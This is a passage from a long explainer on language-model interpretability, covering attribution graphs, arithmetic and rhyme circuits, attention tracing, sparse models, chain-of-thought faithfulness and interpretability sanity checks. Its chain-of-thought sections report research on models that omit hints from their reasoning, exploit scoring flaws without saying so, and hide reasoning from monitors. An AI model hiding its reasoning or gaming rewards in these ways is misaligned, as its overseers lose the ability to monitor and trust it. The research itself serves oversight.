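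Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't U.S. states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

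The model's answers are better evidence here than the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure holds the layers up to a chosen depth at the altered values, so any feature before that depth automatically changes in line with the graph's direct effects. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will also change as the graph predicts.

Arora and colleagues, whose graphs use neurons instead of transcoder features, found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their automatic search returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like those in the Claude study. Steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except the one for the word "state". For most of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron switched the top answer from the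 capital to the state.

Researchers found the same steps in another model using different units, so transcoders probably didn't create them. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons don't show what the other 234 contribute.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

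The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries and can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum. A feature's input is the sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, f(x) + g(y). For any f and g,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

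Suppose each number adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, and the feature fires when that input is positive. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but it can do so by combining the outputs of several table entries.

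Suppressing the features for the last digits disrupted that route and left the estimate of size mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the feature for 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic. The interventions support the two-route explanation but don't allow exact predictions.

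The same table entry was also active in texts that contain no addition problem. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature was active just before the year, and replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in this conversation showed the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers propose that the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's explanations in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately because it helped predict numbers.

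The graph is incomplete, so some part of the model may still carry a 1. But the interventions support the parallel routes, and no evidence from inside the model has confirmed the method it described. So a written explanation can describe the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about how the model produced the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

The replacement model is much less accurate without its error terms. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

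Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on an answer leads back to the prompt. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of it did, and the rest started at error terms, which have no arrows leading into them. In an extreme case, Claude refused a request, written with garbled spelling, for a program that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

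Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

Graphs normally include only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that the features for being unable to answer are inactive. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

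The labels can also be wrong. Because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues could plot when each addition feature fired. The plots showed that they had mislabeled several features when they read only example texts. For instance, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. No such complete plot exists for a topic like refusals.

When the researchers tested pairs of features more systematically, the influence predicted by the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried interventions at several depths and reported the one with the largest effect, so those tests support the direction of an arrow more than its exact strength.

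### Why attention went where it did

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out the main step in some answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, the step that the work on induction heads explains.

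Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. The query and the key behind each attention score come from vectors that an SAE can approximate as sums of features. If the current position has features with activations a_i and directions u_i, and the earlier position has b_j and v_j, the score is approximately

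sum over all i and j of a_i b_j (u_i W_Q) · (v_j W_K),

apart from scaling, biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

For Aunt Sally, one group of heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and the stream there then contained a mark that the word was the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because of this mark and partly because it was a name. When the researchers removed the mark from the keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This is the induction circuit again, but it matches by meaning as well as by exact token. The researchers had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated for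 those that stopped attending, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

The method only partly explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The attention heads that selected the answer attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a different option changed the model's choice. But error terms obscured how the model identified 1945 as correct.

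In another case, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear sign of the steps they had expected, which were recalling the banana's color and then comparing it with yellow. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the color in the question fit, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

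Explaining one position's high score doesn't fully explain attention, because the softmax sets each position's weight relative to the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing what a head does across many texts, since its role in one prompt may not be its only one.

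### Tracing is fast, but reading is slow

Anthropic has since made its tracing tools open source, and other groups use them on open models. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

Researchers have also applied the method to new kinds of questions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Gemma 3 model that accepts images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how a reasoning model's calculation differs from that of a base model. These graphs are simpler, but they leave everything the two models share unexplained.

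People still have to label and group the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has language models do this, which could make it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. The test covered 15 reference graphs from a single model. The grouping method doesn't yet use the features' layers, their positions or the arrows between them, all of which people rely on when they read a graph.

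### Models built to be traced

A more radical approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

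The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed every other part of the model at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. The models performed much worse when the researchers removed the circuit and kept the rest.

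One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward network, one neuron fires for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to pass the kind of mark to later steps. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

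A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them give an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

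This is unusually good evidence for a circuit, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had been looking for. But Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They were less sure about the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

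The approach is impractical for leading models because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other kind. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

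### Splitting up the weights

Other researchers leave the dense model as it is and split its weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A piece acts on a vector x by taking the dot product v · x and multiplying u by the result. Each piece therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, as a neuron does. But these directions can be at any angle to the neurons' directions, and pieces can belong to attention as well as to feed-forward networks.

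A matrix can be split like this in endless ways. The researchers look for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces for any given token. A second network estimates which pieces those are, and training then removes the others, fully or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and a search picks others that change the output the most. The output should stay nearly the same in every case.

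Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, and both look unnecessary. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, which shows that the model was using it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use. The model needs an average of 205 of them at each token position. Many of the pieces in attention layers span several heads. For instance, several heads can share the work of copying information from the previous token, which is the first step of an induction circuit. If they do, a circuit diagram drawn head by head would split one operation into fragments.

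In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) had already used an earlier version of this method on a toy model and recovered its two-step induction circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball.

The pieces still don't fully reproduce the model. With all of them switched on, it predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the pieces marked as needed, it does as well as the original did after about 12%. The split holds up under a short search for damaging combinations of pieces, but a longer search finds some that completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good explanation wouldn't need to survive every such attack, though they don't know exactly how much it should survive.

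Because the pieces are parts of the weights, researchers can use them to edit the model. In a first demonstration, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand part of the calculation that their small model uses to predict words for emotions, and its predictions changed as they intended. GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as that model.

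## Why is a long response harder to explain than its next word?

An attribution graph explains one token, and most lens readings and written descriptions cover one vector. A response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes, and its probability is a product of 1,000 factors,

P(response) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₁₀₀₀,

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Explaining the next word explains only the first factor.

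Small errors build up over a long response. If an account of the model predicted each token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get every token of a 1,000-token response right about once in 23,000 attempts. But people rarely need the exact wording explained. Someone who asks why a chatbot advised against a loan wants to know what led the model to that advice, which it could have worded in many ways.

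The wording still matters, because each chosen token becomes input for the tokens after it. The responses in the Feynman test diverged at token 103, and a claim at token 800 may likewise result from a random draw that early in the text. To find out, researchers have to look at what else the model might have written.

### Results that stay in the cache

When the model computes token 800, the keys and values in its cache hold results that it calculated at earlier tokens but that don't appear in the transcript.

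*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how such a result can appear late in the text. In a variant of Lindsey's test of injected thoughts, the researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had noticed an injected thought. The model's most likely word for the thought was "elephant", which the Jacobian lens had already listed at a comma in the user's message. The researchers then added the direction for a different word, such as "lightning", at the positions of that message, and in most trials the model named the new word. In the "lightning" example, the model didn't write the word earlier in the reply, so the added direction changed the text only when the model named the thought.

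### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model can represent possible rhyme words before it starts a line of verse, instead of looking for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

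When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They repeated the substitution on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the new word about 70% of the time.

The 2026 study got the same kind of result with a different tool. Swapping "fight" for "light" also changed the word before the rhyme. In both studies, the researchers changed a concept before the model wrote the line, and the model wrote a different line. This is strong evidence that the model had used the planned word.

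Smaller models plan less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models often represented a rhyme before writing it, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Shorter-range planning was easier to find, such as when a feature for "accountant" led the model to write "an" instead of "a". Even the plans found in Claude cover only one line of verse, so they don't explain how a model keeps to an argument over several pages.

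### Why writing the steps down helps

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text lets them carry out more dependent steps than one forward pass allows. If the model computes an intermediate result in layer 60, only the layers after 60 can read it from the cache at later positions, because information within the network never moves back to an earlier layer. The number of layers therefore limits the longest chain of dependent steps in one forward pass, however long the prompt is. A written token avoids this limit because it enters the next pass at the first layer.

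Claude Opus 4.5 reached the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 only in its final layers, so it might run out of layers on a calculation with several more steps. If the model first writes "21", the result of 4 + 17, the next pass can use that number from its first layer.

This makes written reasoning useful evidence, but the model may not need it for every question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests on Claude models by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. In those tests, writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions, where the model would usually have given the same answer anyway.

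### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of single sentences in a model's reasoning. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and kept the runs in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence. For example, if 90% of runs are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence has a large effect on the answer.

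One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, 20 in total, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was heading for 20 until it proposed converting the number to decimal to count another way. Resampling showed that this proposal changed the model's course, although the sentence contains no calculation. More generally, sentences that set a plan or returned to an earlier step tended to matter more than those that carried out arithmetic.

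This method handles the branching that makes long responses hard to explain, because it compares the answers that many possible texts reach. It takes a lot of computation, since a text of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations. It also doesn't explain why the model wrote the important sentence, which is again a question about vectors.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Resampling can find influential sentences only among those the model wrote. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested for influences missing from the text. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favored the option, and others were answer keys in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested option with the hint, the hint had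 probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as information obtained without permission, the figures were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out (2,064 tokens) than when it mentioned it (1,439 tokens), so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

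The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, at least one answer is wrong, and its reasons can't both describe a sound comparison. Models sometimes changed their argument between such questions to support the same answer. Reasoning models did this less often than others but were still not entirely faithful.

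Written reasoning is still useful despite these rates. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested whether a second model could detect misbehavior, found that reading the reasoning worked better than reading only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. This is compatible with Claude's reasoning being longer when it omitted the hint, because the hint study compared reasoning that did and didn't mention one particular influence. Longer reasoning can reveal more overall and still leave out the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described this source of evidence as fragile.

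### Newer models write down less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on competition math problems, measuring each problem's length by the time a person needs to solve it. It estimated the length at which each model's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though the institute warns that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems.

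An outside test had a similar result. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how Gould, Ward and colleagues built a set of more than 30,000 questions for such measurements and used it to test 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, and they predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 of the set's 43 benchmarks in September 2026 and estimated its time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour.

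That range is wide because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks. The estimate was 2.5 hours when fitted to Astra's short-answer results alone. It fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. The individual scores don't depend on this assumption. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, while GPT-5.5 got 63% of such questions right. On competition math, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%, but Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

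The same test shows that extra tokens can help even when they hold no information about the problem. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each math question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. Each number adds a position where the layers can calculate something that later positions can use. Lanham and colleagues had found no such gain in 2023, and on a test of strategic reasoning, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14 points. Still, the gain on math questions means that the words of a chain of thought can be a poor record of what the model calculates while processing them.

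Astra can also separate its written reasoning from its answer. In one test, OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. In its reasoning, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example by alternating upper- and lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

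A trivia question needs little reasoning, so the desk and the mug don't show that Astra can hide a long calculation. OpenAI tested that separately by giving Astra a coding task and asking it to secretly solve a math problem as well, one that takes the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. The model apparently still has to write down its steps for problems this hard.

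When Astra wasn't told to hide anything, its reasoning was usually shorter than its predecessor's and more often empty. This accounted for most of the evidence missing from its reasoning, and the gap between the two models mostly closed when they wrote equally long texts. The gap remained in one set of health questions, where adding a piece of information to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds given in its reasoning seemed independent of that information. Yet its final answers to those questions acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A reader who wants to know what influenced a response should therefore check both the reasoning and the final answer.

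### Why models need fewer written steps

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training were better at answering without written reasoning, and so were models with certain changes in architecture. Because that stage of training aims to lower perplexity, OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for this link and asks other companies to publish their figures.

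One such architecture is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. This raises the limit on how many dependent steps the model can take before it has to write anything. draganover cites a press report that Astra works this way. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately accepted less visibility in return for better performance, but the company had not confirmed this when TNW (2026) covered the reports in September.

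### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A model can also skip the words altogether. Normally the program picks a token and looks up its embedding as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, used the model's last vector instead:

ordinary: next input = embedding of the chosen token

latent: next input = final vector h.

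A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits of information. A vector as long as GPT-3's, with 16 bits per number, can hold nearly 200,000 bits, although a model would use only part of that capacity.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to replace its written steps with a few such vectors. It then solved 34% of school math problems, compared with 43% with written steps and 17% with no intermediate steps. On a logic task that required searching through many possible connections, it got 97% right with vectors and 78% with written steps.

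The search result fits what the researchers found when they read the vectors with the unembedding matrix. One problem asked how many meters someone runs in a week if they run three 60-meter sprints on each of three days. The first vector gave high scores to both "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3). These are the first steps of two different routes to the answer, 540, and a written step could have contained only one of them.

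A lens can therefore recover some latent reasoning, at least in a small model doing arithmetic. But latent reasoning has no sentences for a person to read or for Bogdan's method to replace, so researchers would first have to find the steps in the vectors, which is as uncertain as it is in an ordinary forward pass.

### One set of features for a whole turn

Reading vectors across a long response produces too much material. If a sparse autoencoder finds 50 active features at each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has 50,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried a simple remedy, which Anthropic published as preliminary work in June 2026. They average the residual stream over all n tokens in a turn, meaning one message from the user or the model,

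x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and train the autoencoder on these averages. The whole reply then has about as many active features as a single token had before.

They tested this on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged autoencoder's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what a reader would want to know. Its features also stayed useful on turns 150 times as long as the average training turn.

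A judge model preferred the turn-averaged features to the ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens. A turn-averaged feature can indicate that a reply contains a mistake, but finding the token where the mistake began requires going back to the separate vectors.

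## How can a true explanation be told from a plausible one?

Most interpretability methods produce a result no matter what researchers apply them to. A sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, a probe a direction, and a verbalizer sentences. A readable result is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. It is stronger evidence if the method would have given a visibly worse result had the explanation been false.

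Neuroscientists ran into this problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false discoveries, and that correcting for chance removes only the easiest of them.

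### Meaning in an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned concept that a method finds there is an error. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test SAEs. They took Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions whose weights were random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on both versions. A language model labeled 100 features per SAE, then judged from each label alone which highlighted tokens had really activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random networks did about as well as those for the trained ones.

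In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the labels then scored barely above chance. This suggests that the good scores depend on each token keeping the same embedding. A random network then still produces similar vectors whenever the same token appears, so an SAE can find a feature for "because" and a labeler can correctly describe the text that activates it, without describing anything the network learned.

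Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since keeping words apart is a simple kind of computation. But they also found that in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. SAEs do find something extra in a trained network, but a high average label score doesn't show it.

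Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "excellent" show whether a review is positive, and a random network keeps them distinct enough for a probe to learn them.

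The test behind this comparison is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1).

If the trained network beats all 100 random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, beating them all would still give a p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some findings pass the test, but with a smaller effect. In a small Pythia model, the embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After a pass through random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. Training therefore adds geographic information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

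Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, but kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. The labels of these features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. On a test of editing facts inside the model, the restricted SAEs matched the normal ones or did slightly better.

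Keeping the directions "close to random" still left training plenty of room to learn, though. Each direction had to stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which let it reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Learned directions do matter, because fixing them completely lowered the share of variation explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

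One test looks for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a text's language or topic. At one setting, even completely fixed random directions reached 70% accuracy on this test, the same as learned directions. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

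### Many explanations for one network

Even when a network has learned its task, the evidence may fit several incompatible explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

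The researchers tried every way of removing parts of this network and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then listed the interpretations of each circuit that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

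As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Redundancy is one reason that different explanations can fit the same behavior, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B gives the right answers. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B can't predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the circuit that contains both.

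Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail a test like this, since the researchers checked only that each circuit could do the task on its own. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they already passed a test based on interventions.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable as long as they agree on every case that matters. Where they disagree, researchers can test them against each other, as they did with the Clock and the Pizza.

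It is unclear how serious the problem is for language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The same may be true of a language model, which uses the same weights for many tasks. But a language model also has far more parts, which could allow more explanations, and nobody can list all its circuits to check.

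### What a substitute leaves out

An explanation built from SAE features describes the reconstruction of a vector, which may lack something the model needs. To measure the loss, researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and let the forward pass continue. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI with an SAE that had 16 million features and covered one layer of GPT-4. A common score for such a test is

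loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss when the whole vector is zero. The SAE scored 98.2%. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

Both figures can describe the same damage, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, zeroing the vector raises it to 12, and replacing the vector with the SAE's output raises it to 2.18. The score is then 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. It is high because zeroing the vector destroys nearly everything the model has calculated, so even a crude substitute does much better. The comparison with computing power is stricter because loss falls slowly as training grows. If the last tenfold increase in training lowered the loss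 by only 0.18, using the SAE's output cancels the benefit of that increase.

The stricter scale is probably the better guide when explaining a capable model. Much of the early drop in loss comes from learning common patterns such as basic grammar, while later training lowers the loss only a little but adds rarer knowledge and harder skills. But the 10% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the model's concepts are missing, or show which abilities suffer.

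Training a more accurate SAE is only a partial solution, because keeping the description short means accepting some error. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text from Stanford University, points out that without a sparsity penalty, an SAE could simply copy its input. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every vector. Both SAEs would be perfectly accurate but useless.

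*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the language model slightly so that it works better with the reconstructions. The features then describe the adjusted model, so someone still has to check that the original works the same way. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing circuits in the model's own neurons.

### When an intervention misleads

Interventions in the original model avoid the reconstruction error, but they can mislead in two other ways. The first is that other parts of the model can compensate for the part removed. Suppose an attention head normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later head that is usually inactive becomes active and adds 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to matter a quarter as much as it does. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the hydra effect, and the backup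 heads in GPT-2's circuit for names are an example.

When researchers remove an attention head, they can keep later components from compensating by holding them at their values from the normal run. This isolates the head's direct effect, but it also blocks the effects the head normally has through those components. Researchers can also remove several heads together, but they need to know which ones compensate for each other.

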